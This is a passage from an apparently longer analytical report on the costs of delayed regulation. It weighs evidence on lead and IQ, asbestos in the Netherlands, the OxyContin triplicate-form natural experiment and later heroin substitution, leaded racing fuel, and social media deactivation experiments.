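Claire Ernhart, an original member of the team that pooled the seven studies, later objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that the team had measured exposure by blood lead at about the age of the IQ test because that measure had the strongest association with IQ. Its strength might reflect home circumstances that the analysis had not controlled well. In *Lead and IQ in Children*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied that the investigators, including Ernhart, had agreed beforehand to focus on whichever measure proved strongest,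 and that other studies also found recent or lifetime average blood lead a better predictor than early measurements. Agreeing on the rule in advance prevents the team from choosing a measure to suit its conclusion, but the strongest of four measures still tends to be one whose association chance has inflated.

That choice also affects the 824 million estimate. McFarland and colleagues used blood lead measured at ages one to five, but their curve relates IQ to blood lead at school age. Blood lead usually peaks at around two, so a child's level would have been lower by the time of the IQ test, and the calculation may overstate the loss.

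Another objection, from Bowers and Beck, was that the steep start of the curve is a statistical artefact: exposure has a long upper tail and IQ does not, so a curve relating the two is bound to bend. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* counters that, in the pooled data, a straight line fitted only to children with low blood lead is steeper than one fitted only to children with high blood lead. A later reanalysis of the same data also found a larger effect at low levels.

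The effect of lead on IQ remains least certain at the lowest blood levels. *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*, another reanalysis of the seven studies, found that below 5 µg/dL the influence of the mother's IQ, education and marital status and of the quality of the home may exceed, or at least obscure, the effect of lead. But *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* reports that IQ still fell as lead rose in a group of 261 children who averaged only 1.7 µg/dL. If lead did no harm below 5 µg/dL, the total would drop by about two-fifths. *Childhood lead exposure in France* repeats its calculation with three thresholds for harm, at 1.5, 2.4 and 10 µg/dL. The American estimate would be more useful if it had done the same.

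Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect, could also make the curve too steep. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues (2023) reviewed observational studies of lead and learning. After adjusting for this bias and for differences between families, they estimated a loss of 0.12 standard deviations for each 2.7-fold increase in blood lead (one natural log unit). That equals 1.8 points on an IQ scale, compared with 2.7 points in the pooled studies. If lead affects IQ scores the same way as learning scores, the total American loss would be about 550 million points.

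Natural experiments, which compare people separated by a law, date or border they did not choose, point the other way. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, note that in five studies allowing a direct comparison, this method gave larger effects on cognition than ordinary regression did. This is probably because a single blood test is a poor measure of years of exposure, which weakens the association that regression can detect. It seems very likely that lead lowered IQ on a large scale, but estimates of the loss could be off by a third or more in either direction.

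### Extending the method to mental illness

In *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (2025, first published online in December 2024), McFarland, Reuben and Hauer kept the exposure estimates but replaced the IQ curve with published associations between childhood lead exposure and mental health. Their main measure is a single score for a person's liability to mental disorder, scaled like IQ with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They estimated that by 2015 lead had added 602 million points to Americans' scores, an average of 1.9 each, which they translated into 151 million excess mental disorders.

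Psychiatric News (2024) explained that every three points gained by someone above a certain threshold produce one new diagnosis. At that rate, 151 million disorders account for about 453 million points, and the remaining quarter of the points presumably went to people below the threshold. The 151 million figure counts disorders rather than people, since one person can have several, but a caption in Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* said lead had cost "151 million Americans some well-being".

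McFarland and colleagues state that their results assume the published associations are causal. This is a larger assumption here than for IQ because the evidence is thinner. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*, for instance, followed 579 New Zealanders whose blood lead was measured at age 11. Each additional 5 µg/dL was associated with 1.49 more points on the same kind of score at age 38, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 2.77. Applied to a whole population, that interval would give a total anywhere from about a seventh of the central estimate to nearly double it. After adjustment for family background, the difference between children above and below 10 µg/dL was no longer statistically significant.

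The results also fit together poorly. The researchers estimate that lead raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.64 standard deviations across the population but overall liability to mental disorder by only 0.13, probably because the two figures are based on different studies. They attribute both increases entirely to leaded petrol, although the blood tests also picked up lead from paint and pipes.

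### The price of a gram of lead

Economists usually put a price on lost IQ through earnings. Andersen and Clubb give a loss of 2% to 3% of lifetime income per IQ point. A poisoned toddler would have earned most of that income decades later, which is largely why the two prices per gram mentioned earlier are so far apart. A third estimate uses a rate in between:

| Discount rate | Damage per gram of lead | Basis |
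|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.08 | American study, 1983 prices |
| 1.4% | €1.50 | European estimate published in 2010, urban emissions |
| None | €5.90 | European study, 2004 prices |

The currencies, years and studies differ, so discounting alone does not explain the gaps between these prices. For someone who would earn the same amount every year from age 20 to 64, each euro of those earnings has an average value at birth of about 57 cents at a 1.4% discount rate and under 4 cents at 10%. Discounting alone would therefore reduce €5.90 to about €3.30 at 1.4% and €0.20 at 10%. The rest of the fall to €1.50 must come from other assumptions, of which Andersen and Clubb single out how much lead reaches people through food and how much old lead the wind lifts back into the air.

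Petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre until the 1970s. Valuing the damage at €1.50 per gram of lead, Andersen and Clubb estimate that it came to 4% to 6% of GDP a year in EU countries. They call the estimate conservative because it excludes heart disease in adults. The EPA's 1985 analysis used a far lower value per gram, but it still helped persuade the Reagan administration to remove most of the lead from petrol.

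### Global estimates

Lead still reaches people through battery recycling, paint, spices, cookware and old dust. The most recent global monetary estimate, by Chen and colleagues, puts the cost of childhood exposure at $3.4 trillion a year, just over 2% of world output. They estimated blood lead among people under 20 in each country, then converted it to lost IQ and lost earnings. Under alternative assumptions, the total ranged from $780 billion to $4.9 trillion. The loss ranged from 5.3% to 17.7% of lifetime earnings in Africa and from 0.2% to 7.5% in North America. The North American range is proportionally much wider because most children there now have little lead in their blood, so the result depends almost entirely on the disputed effect of low blood lead on IQ.

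*Lead Exposure Poses Considerable Global Health, Economic Burden* summarises Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's estimate that lead exposure cost $6.0 trillion in 2019. Children's lost IQ made up 23% of that, and adult deaths from heart disease made up the other 77%. The World Bank's *A World Without Lead* gives a range of $1.9 trillion to $6 trillion for the deaths alone.

Estimates of deaths from lead vary widely. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 0.9 million deaths to lead, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana attributed 5.5 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which leads the Global Burden of Disease study, now estimates 3.5 million for 2023 (Shetty 2026, *Over 800 Million Children Have Unsafe Lead Levels In Their Blood*). Exposure cannot have quadrupled in four years, so most of the increase must come from changes in method, much as it did for opioids.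 The causal evidence is also weaker for adults. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* counted eleven natural experiments on test scores but only two on deaths among adults, one of them about leaded racing fuel. It described the 5.5 million figure as big but plausible.

The World Bank concludes that the cost of inaction far outweighs the cost of solutions. However, its estimate of trillions of dollars covers the total burden, and no programme would remove all of it. Crawfurd and colleagues estimate that lead accounts for over a fifth of the gap in learning between rich and poor countries, but they expect targeted programmes for the most exposed children to raise learning by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and broad public health campaigns by less than 0.05. These smaller gains are the relevant comparison for the cost of the programmes.

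### Asbestos: what a 28-year delay cost the Netherlands

A Dutch study estimated the cost of delaying a ban on asbestos. Gee and Greenberg report it in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and the study projected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs from 1969 to 2030. A ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of those victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. That is roughly 1,200 victims for each year of delay.

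Unlike the lead and opioid totals, this estimate specifies an alternative rule and a date for it. The date is defensible because the study bases it on evidence linking asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is usually fatal within a year. In 1960, researchers in South Africa published 47 cases, all but two in people with known exposure to asbestos, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Inspectors had warned about asbestos dust since 1898, but choosing that year would have produced a far larger number.

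Mesothelioma deaths are also easier to count, because asbestos is the main cause of the disease and a case is strong evidence of exposure. Counting them does not require a dose-response curve for low doses. Lung cancer deaths are harder to attribute. Gee and Greenberg cite research in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk by five, smoking alone by ten, and both together by more than fifty. Many of the deaths among people exposed to both would have been avoided if either exposure had been absent, so adding the asbestos toll to the tobacco toll counts them twice.

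About 18,600 people would have fallen ill even with the earlier ban. Mesothelioma appears on average some 40 years after first exposure, so most of them had presumably breathed the dust before 1965, though asbestos already in buildings would have kept harming others. Because of this lag, about half of the period was still in the future when Heerings wrote the study in 1999, so the number of later victims is a projection.

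Gee and Greenberg do not describe how Heerings calculated the savings, and Heerings did the study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a campaigning organisation. A saving of 34,000 seems to require a prompt ban that people obeyed. Britain's record suggests caution about assuming this, because its 1931 asbestos regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

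The savings are also gross figures that leave out the cost of doing without asbestos. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called an outright ban "ludicrous", arguing that asbestos saved more lives, through fire protection and other uses, than it could endanger. The journal badly underestimated the deaths, but a ban in 1965 would have had some cost. Substitutes were available for most uses by the 1970s and for some much earlier. Many American oil refineries, for example, had mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. But a Dutch builder in 1965 would have had fewer alternatives than one in 1975, and some of the synthetic fibres then available later turned out to cause cancer too.

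## Natural experiments: places with and without the rule

The estimates of harm from opioids, lead and asbestos all compare the real world with a calculated one. Occasionally, differences in the law allow something closer to an observed comparison. When only some states adopt a rule, people in the others live without it in the same years and the same national economy, with the same products on sale. An exemption can be just as useful, because it keeps an old hazard in a few places after a ban has removed it from the rest, and researchers can observe what happens when the exemption ends.

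### Two subtractions

The standard technique is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in places with a rule, then subtract the change in places without one. Measuring changes removes lasting differences between places, such as one state being poorer than another, and the subtraction removes the effect of events common to all of them, such as a recession.

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used the technique to estimate how many drug deaths resulted from the launch of OxyContin in 1996. At the time, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, including OxyContin, on a state-issued form with three copies. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing.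 These *triplicate states* had introduced the forms between 1939 and 1982, so none did so because of OxyContin.

| Drug overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | 1991–1995 | 1996–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without triplicate forms | 3.89 | 5.46 | +1.57 |
| Triplicate states | 5.66 | 5.94 | +0.28 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 1.29 |

The researchers published the 1.29 and three of the four death rates, and the fourth rate, 5.94, follows from them. If deaths in the states without forms had risen only as much as in the triplicate states, their rate would have been 4.17 instead of 5.46. On this estimate, greater exposure to OxyContin raised overdose deaths there by 31%. The triplicate states still had a higher death rate from 1996 to 2000, so comparing only the rates for those years would have suggested the opposite.

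The 4.17 figure is a counterfactual estimate that is right only if death rates in the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without OxyContin. Nobody can test that directly, but the rates did move roughly in parallel from 1983 to 1995, before the drug's launch. Rates started higher in the triplicate states, partly because more people there died from cocaine.

The match was not perfect, however. The yearly estimates for 1996 to 2017 average 4.21 extra deaths per 100,000 when the base year is 1995, and about 4.8 when the base is the average of 1991 to 1995. The gap between the two groups must therefore have narrowed by about 0.6 before anyone could buy OxyContin. That is nearly half of the 1.29 in the table, so the estimate for the first five years is shaky. The problem matters much less for later years, because the estimated effect reached 11.3 deaths per 100,000 in 2017.

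### Why OxyContin avoided the triplicate states

Alpert and colleagues used public-records requests to obtain internal documents that courts had unsealed after lawsuits against Purdue Pharma. The documents show that Purdue paid for focus groups with doctors before the launch. Doctors in triplicate states disliked the extra paperwork and feared giving the government grounds to question their treatment of pain. The market researchers advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

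In 2000 the triplicate states received 0.43 doses of OxyContin per person, 38% of the 1.14 doses in other states. (One dose here is equivalent to 60 milligrams of morphine.) From 1996 to 2017 the states without forms averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that with the same low exposure as the triplicate states, they would have had 4.21 fewer, or 34%. For deaths involving opioids, they would have had 3.16 fewer out of 6.98, or 45%.

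One of the most persuasive checks uses hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that belonged to a less strictly controlled class and did not need the forms. Both groups of states received almost the same amount per person throughout, so the triplicate states were not simply places where doctors avoided opioids. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern as overdoses, which makes general despair or economic decline a less likely explanation. The effect was larger when the researchers compared the four biggest triplicate states only with Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan. It also held when they looked only at urban counties, controlled for other drug policies, or left out any one state.

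The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Adjusting for the age, race, education and size of each state's population lowers the average effect from 4.8 to about 3.6 deaths per 100,000. Allowing each region its own trend lowers it to about 3.2. That is roughly a quarter of the death rate in the states without forms, down from a third.

With only five triplicate states, their better results could also be due to chance. To test for this, the researchers randomly chose five other states 10,000 times and treated them as the triplicate states. The chosen states never did as well, relative to the rest, as the real triplicate states. But in about 4% of the draws for each period, 1996 to 2000 and 2011 to 2017, they did worse than the rest by at least as large a margin. Small groups of states can evidently differ widely from the others for unrelated reasons.

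The five states had all abandoned the forms by 2004, yet the gap in deaths kept growing. To find out why, Alpert and colleagues looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had used triplicate forms but dropped them in 1994. Overdose deaths there rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had forms. Prescribing habits formed under the rule therefore seem not to have protected people after it ended, and the researchers attribute the lasting gap to marketing. Purdue's sales representatives concentrated on doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, so states with higher early sales got more visits later. Between 2013 and 2016, companies' payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin were still 44% to 71% higher per resident in the states without forms.

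The researchers had no state-level marketing figures from the time of the launch, so for those years they relied on Purdue's plans. Arteaga and Barone (2023), in *A Manufactured Tragedy*, use other geographic variation in Purdue's records and reach a similar conclusion. They find a strong causal link between where the company aimed its promotion and later growth in prescription opioids.

### How much of the crisis OxyContin explains

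Alpert and colleagues estimate that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996, which is the study's best-known number and also the most open to challenge. They attribute each year's gap in deaths between the two groups to the gap in supply, which was 0.71 doses per person in 2000. The country as a whole received 0.92 doses per person, so they multiply each year's gap in deaths by 0.92/0.71. For 2017, this turns 11.3 deaths per 100,000 into 14.6. Subtracting each year's estimated deaths from the national figures leaves a rise of 1.44 per 100,000 instead of the actual 6.89.

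The 34% is an estimate of an avoidable burden, because it compares the states without forms with places that really had them. The 79% compares the country with one where nobody had ever sold OxyContin. No state was in that position, so the researchers had to assume a straight-line relationship between supply and deaths all the way down to zero supply. They acknowledge that they could not test this.

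A later critique, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, argues that conceptual and empirical problems leave the study's evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. It accepts that the drug accounts for some of the increase in deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids from 1991 to 2012. That increase cannot easily explain why the two groups of states diverged, since hydrocodone spread equally in both. But difference-in-differences removes any increase common to both groups, so it is poorly suited to measuring how many deaths the general increase caused. The objection therefore weakens the 79% figure more than the 34% figure.

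### From five states to the whole country

The states without triplicate forms had about 179 million residents in the early 1990s. At 4.21 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents each year, requiring the forms in all of these states would have prevented about 7,500 deaths a year, or 166,000 over the 22 years. Including population growth would raise the total somewhat. At $10 million per death, close to the value that federal economists used for opioids, the loss is about $1.7 trillion. This estimate is based on a specific alternative rule and starting date, but it needs several corrections before it could count as the cost of inaction.

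The first correction is for marketing that Purdue may have moved between states. The company could avoid the triplicate states because it could sell in others, and some of the marketing it withheld from Texas may have gone to Florida. Suppose it had planned one unit of sales effort per person everywhere, then halved this in the triplicate states, where 31% of Americans lived, and moved the rest elsewhere. People in the other states would have received 1.22 units, and a comparison would show a gap of 0.72, although effort in the triplicate states had fallen by only 0.5.

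If every state had required the forms, Purdue could not have shifted its effort to states without them. If it had kept its budget, everyone would have received one unit, and people in the states that actually had no forms would have been spared 0.22 units, less than a third of the measured gap. If Purdue had instead halved its effort everywhere, they would have been spared the full 0.72. These quantities are invented, but they show that a correct local comparison can overstate the effect of a national rule by a factor of three.

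If triplicate forms had been required nationally, Purdue seems more likely to have cut its marketing budget than to have left it unchanged. Its market researchers thought that doctors in triplicate states would write too few prescriptions to justify a separate marketing effort. But the patent on MS Contin, Purdue's older morphine drug, was about to expire, so the company badly needed a replacement. Purdue might also have fought the forms harder. Its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to influence the rules on prescribing opioids in triplicate states, and national forms would have given it reason to spend far more.

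Other influences could make the local estimate too low. If people carried pills from Nevada to California, some Californians died because Nevada didn't require the forms, and a national rule would have prevented those deaths too. Purdue may also have marketed less in comparison states that used other kinds of paper prescription form, which would have narrowed the measured gap.

The $1.7 trillion also leaves out any pain that went untreated because of the forms. In 2001 only 57.6% of California's doctors had requested triplicate forms, so the rest could not prescribe OxyContin or any other opioid in its class, even to patients in severe pain. Alpert and colleagues do not estimate how much pain relief OxyContin provided. Without that figure nobody can calculate the net loss from having no forms, although the untreated pain would have to be very great to outweigh 7,500 deaths a year.

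The states without forms never adopted them, so the study compares having the rule in 1996 with not having it at all. Its figure therefore also doesn't measure the cost of delay. Calculating the cost of waiting until 2001 or 2010 would require knowing what a restriction achieves when many people are already addicted.

### The 2010 reformulation and the move to heroin

Purdue itself provided some evidence on late restrictions. OxyContin released its dose over 12 hours, but users had learned to get the whole dose at once by crushing or dissolving the pill. In April 2010 the company introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%.

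Because OxyContin was reformulated nationwide, no state could serve as an untouched comparison. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) instead compared states where OxyContin misuse had been high with states where it had been low, expecting the new pill to matter most in the high-misuse states. Before 2010, both groups had nearly identical heroin death rates. From 2011, heroin deaths rose fastest where misuse had been highest. Each percentage point by which the reformulation reduced the misuse rate led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolating nationally, they concluded that the new pill may explain up to 80% of the threefold increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

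The timing supports Alpert and colleagues. The heroin death rate broke from its earlier trend in the month after the reformulation, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Some medical researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise earlier. Alpert and colleagues reply that a slight rise from 2007 cannot explain a sharp break in 2010.

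*Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that users also moved to legal drugs. In a small survey of 153 former OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped abusing drugs.

Later government restrictions also seem to have achieved less than the triplicate forms. The Cato Institute's *Mortality and Socioeconomic Consequences of Prescription Opioids* summarises a study of state laws against pill mills and modern prescription-tracking databases. These policies significantly reduced opioid sales but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The estimates are imprecise. Pill-mill laws appeared to reduce drug deaths among young men by 25%, but even that could have been chance.

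Substitution complicates any estimate of the harm from delay. The reformulation suggests that a restriction starting in 2010 would have saved far fewer lives than one starting in 1996, and perhaps none, so the 34% reduction from the triplicate study probably does not apply to every year in which regulators could have acted.

The harm from waiting also continues after a restriction takes effect. Just over half of the extra deaths that the triplicate study attributes to OxyContin occurred from 2011 to 2017, after the original pill left the market. Many of them involved heroin and fentanyl, which people turned to after becoming dependent on prescription opioids. Counting only OxyContin deaths during the years of delay would miss these later deaths. This supports the idea that an early rule prevents dependence that later rules cannot undo, though the evidence comes from comparing two different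 restrictions, not from states that adopted the same one at different times.

### Leaded fuel at the racetrack

Lead offers a simpler natural experiment, because residents near racetracks could not become addicted to it and mostly did not know they were breathing it. The American ban on leaded petrol exempted motor racing and aviation. A three-hour race on leaded fuel can emit more lead than 70% of the industrial plants on the federal register of lead emitters do in a year. In 2007 two major racing organisations, NASCAR and ARCA, switched to unleaded fuel.

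Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021), in *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, compared counties exposed to lead from car races with counties farther away, before and after the races switched to unleaded fuel. Exposure in the distant counties did not change. After the switch, the exposed counties had less lead in the air, fewer children with raised blood lead and fewer deaths among elderly people.

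During the national phase-out, catalytic converters removed other pollutants in the same years as unleaded fuel arrived, so nobody can be sure which change improved people's health. The race cars' other emissions did not change, so the improvement near the tracks is easier to attribute to lead.

Hollingsworth and Rudik estimate that each gram of lead added to fuel did more than $1,100 of damage. Their summary for general readers, *The social cost of leaded gasoline* (2020), values the elderly deaths avoided by the races' switch to unleaded fuel at $2.2 billion a year. The two figures imply that the races had been emitting about two tonnes of lead a year.

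This estimate comes closer than the opioid studies to measuring the cost of delay, because the 1996 ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles could have covered racing too. If the races emitted the same amount of lead in each of the eleven years before the switch, the exemption cost about $24 billion in elderly deaths alone. The cost of changing the fuel, which the estimate leaves out, would have to be subtracted, but it seems very unlikely to approach that sum for two racing series.

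A later study, *Lead Exposure Reduces Academic Performance* (Hollingsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2020), measured the effect on children using test results from 2003 to 2014 for Florida pupils aged roughly eight to eleven. It compared schools near racetracks with schools farther away, and children who grew up before the switch with those who came after. Ten additional kilograms of lead emissions over a child's life, about a third of what a 500-mile race produced, lowered test scores by 0.06 standard deviations, about as much as adding three pupils to every class. The estimated loss of lifetime income averaged $2,600 to $4,000 per exposed pupil, and about $8,300 for heavily exposed pupils. Ohio State (2025), where one of the researchers works, reports a figure of $5,200 from the version published in a journal that year.

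These studies measure the effect of emissions directly, without relying on the disputed curve that relates blood lead to IQ. They also provide evidence about low exposure, where the curve is most disputed, because Florida has less lead in its soil than any other state on the American mainland. The same quantity of lead did more harm when it was spread over more years. The effect was smaller in places where people bought more milk and other calcium-rich foods, because calcium limits how much lead the body absorbs.

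The racing estimate of $1,100 of damage per gram of lead does not apply to other periods, however, so multiplying it by the lead that Americans burned in the 1960s would not give a reliable cost of regulating late. Each litre of fuel then contained about a gram of lead. At $1,100 a gram, a motorist who burned 1,000 litres a year would have done $1.1 million of damage annually, and 100 million such motorists would have done $110 trillion, about four times the output of the American economy in 2023. The damage per gram must have been far lower when everyone was breathing lead. This fits the evidence that the first few micrograms in the blood do the most harm, but the estimate for racing may also be too high.

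The estimate is more useful for fuel that people still burn. Aircraft in the United States use more than 500,000 gallons of leaded fuel a day under the remaining exemption. Hollingsworth and Rudik did not study aviation, so they assumed for illustration that a gram of lead from aircraft does about $10 of damage, only 1% as much as a gram from racing. Even under that assumption, a price that covered the damage would be at least three times what pilots were paying.

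## Experiments and rollouts: social media

Researchers could not ethically assign people to take addictive painkillers or breathe lead, so they had to study those hazards through laws and exemptions that happened to divide people into groups. With social media, they can run an experiment by paying randomly chosen users to close their accounts and comparing them with users who keep theirs. Even so, experts disagree more about the cost of regulating social media late than about the cost in any of the other cases. The large experiments found small effects, but they studied adults who left one platform for a few weeks while their friends stayed on it, and governments want to know what would happen if all children stayed off several platforms for years.

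### Paying people to log off

The first large experiment took place in the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for that month. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would leave for $102, and paid them to do so. Those who left scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who stayed. They also asked for less money to leave again, which suggests that their first price partly reflected habit.

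Two of the same economists then led a much larger study with staff of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited adults before the 2020 presidential election. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to deactivate for the first week, the comparison measures the effect of five further weeks. Participants reported before and after how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis.

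| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where the improvement would move a user at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Change in daily time on the platform | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | close to zero |

Both effects are small. On average they are equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result is also not statistically significant by the researchers' own threshold after they adjust for the 61 outcomes they had planned to examine.

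People who left Instagram moved all of their Instagram time to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of their Facebook time. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of swapping one app for others. If TikTok and YouTube do similar harm, leaving all of them at once might help more.

The estimated effects also varied by age and sex. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group. That fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). For Facebook, the effect was larger among people over 35.

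Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and only those willing to leave the platform for $25 a week could join. Some people who would have asked for more money may benefit most from the platform, and others may be the most dependent on it, so it is unclear which way their absence shifts the result.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Someone who deactivates alone still lives among people who use the platform and may miss their news and invitations. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses Facebook's early expansion to measure what happens when a whole community starts using a platform. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. The study combines its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health, and uses difference-in-differences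 to compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with time on the platform over the two and a half years that could be measured. It was larger among students whose age, sex and similar traits put them at higher risk of mental illness, and among those living off campus, who were more likely to miss social events. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that the site made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

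Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for Facebook, makes the most detailed objection in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). He points out that privacy rules let the researchers know only which of four groups a college belonged to. The first group to get Facebook contained elite universities such as Harvard and Duke, and the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group already reported worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the researchers later estimated. The method assumes that the groups' mental health would have changed in parallel without Facebook, which may not be true of groups that started so far apart.

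The result is also no longer statistically significant if either the first or the last group is excluded. Without the first, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. That interval still includes 0.085, so the check weakens the evidence without contradicting it. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had used Facebook longest and may have contained the most vulnerable students, so dropping it would lower the estimate even if the original was right. They also compared students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time, which does not require colleges to change in parallel. Eckles did not assess that analysis.

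Even if the estimate is right, it comes from a site that only college students could join, with no news feed and limited photo sharing. Nobody knows whether the effect applies to fourteen-year-olds watching short videos.

### What users would pay for everyone to leave

Economists usually value a free product by asking how much money people would need to give it up. By that measure, social media is worth a great deal. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this measure can have the wrong sign. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three ways of leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. One was a joint departure, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a college signed up. The prices affected what the students would be paid, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

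| What the student gives up for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, while everyone else stays | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Own account, after the researchers have paid other participants at the college to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Own account and all other participants' accounts together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The gap between the first and last rows reflects what it is like to be left out. Write V for the price of leaving alone, M for what the student gains or loses from the platform's existence, and N for the well-being of someone who does not use it while everyone else does. Then:

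V = M − N

For TikTok, V is $55 and M is −$24, so N is −$79. On average, TikTok's existence makes users worse off by $24 if they use it and by $79 if they don't, so they use it. Standard estimates assume that N is zero, which would make V and M equal. Students who wished the platforms did not exist most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

About 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform. The sample is selective, since only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance that the joint deactivation would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave the platform a more negative value, so doubt probably made the survey understate the trap. To check whether students simply disliked phones or technology companies,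 the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps. Students still placed a large positive value on those apps when everyone would lose them.

The choice of measure can change the sign of a national estimate. For a million TikTok users like these students, the payment they would require to leave on their own implies that the platform provides $715 million of benefits a year, while the amount they would pay for everyone to leave together implies that it does $312 million of damage. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that the average student would pay even more, $43, when non-users are included.

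In a 2018 experiment, users asked for an average of $180 to leave Facebook for four weeks while others stayed. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues multiplied this by 172 million American users to estimate that four weeks of Facebook provided about $31 billion of benefits. Deducting that sum from the benefits of a rule would make almost any restriction look far too costly. Nobody knows what Facebook users would pay for everyone to leave, because the later study did not cover Facebook.

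### The dispute over adolescents

American adolescents and young adults have reported much worse mental health since social media became common. The number of 18- to 23-year-olds who said they had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Between 2008 and 2022, distress scores among those aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt have argued that social media is a major cause.

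The best support for the view that social media harms mental health is the campus study, and deactivation experiments may understate the harm. The experiments last a few weeks, whereas the effect in the campus study grew with exposure. They also remove one person from the network, so they would miss harm that comes from the network itself, which may be much of the total. Even a small average effect can matter in a large population. The campus study's estimate of 0.085 standard deviations means two more students with depression in every hundred.

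Sceptics reply that a coincidence in timing is weak evidence and that the measured effects are too small to explain the trend. When people aged 18 to 24 left Instagram, their emotional state improved by only about 17% as much as the national scores had worsened. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this figure as Instagram's share of the decline, because five weeks away from one app is not the reverse of a whole generation adopting it over fifteen years.

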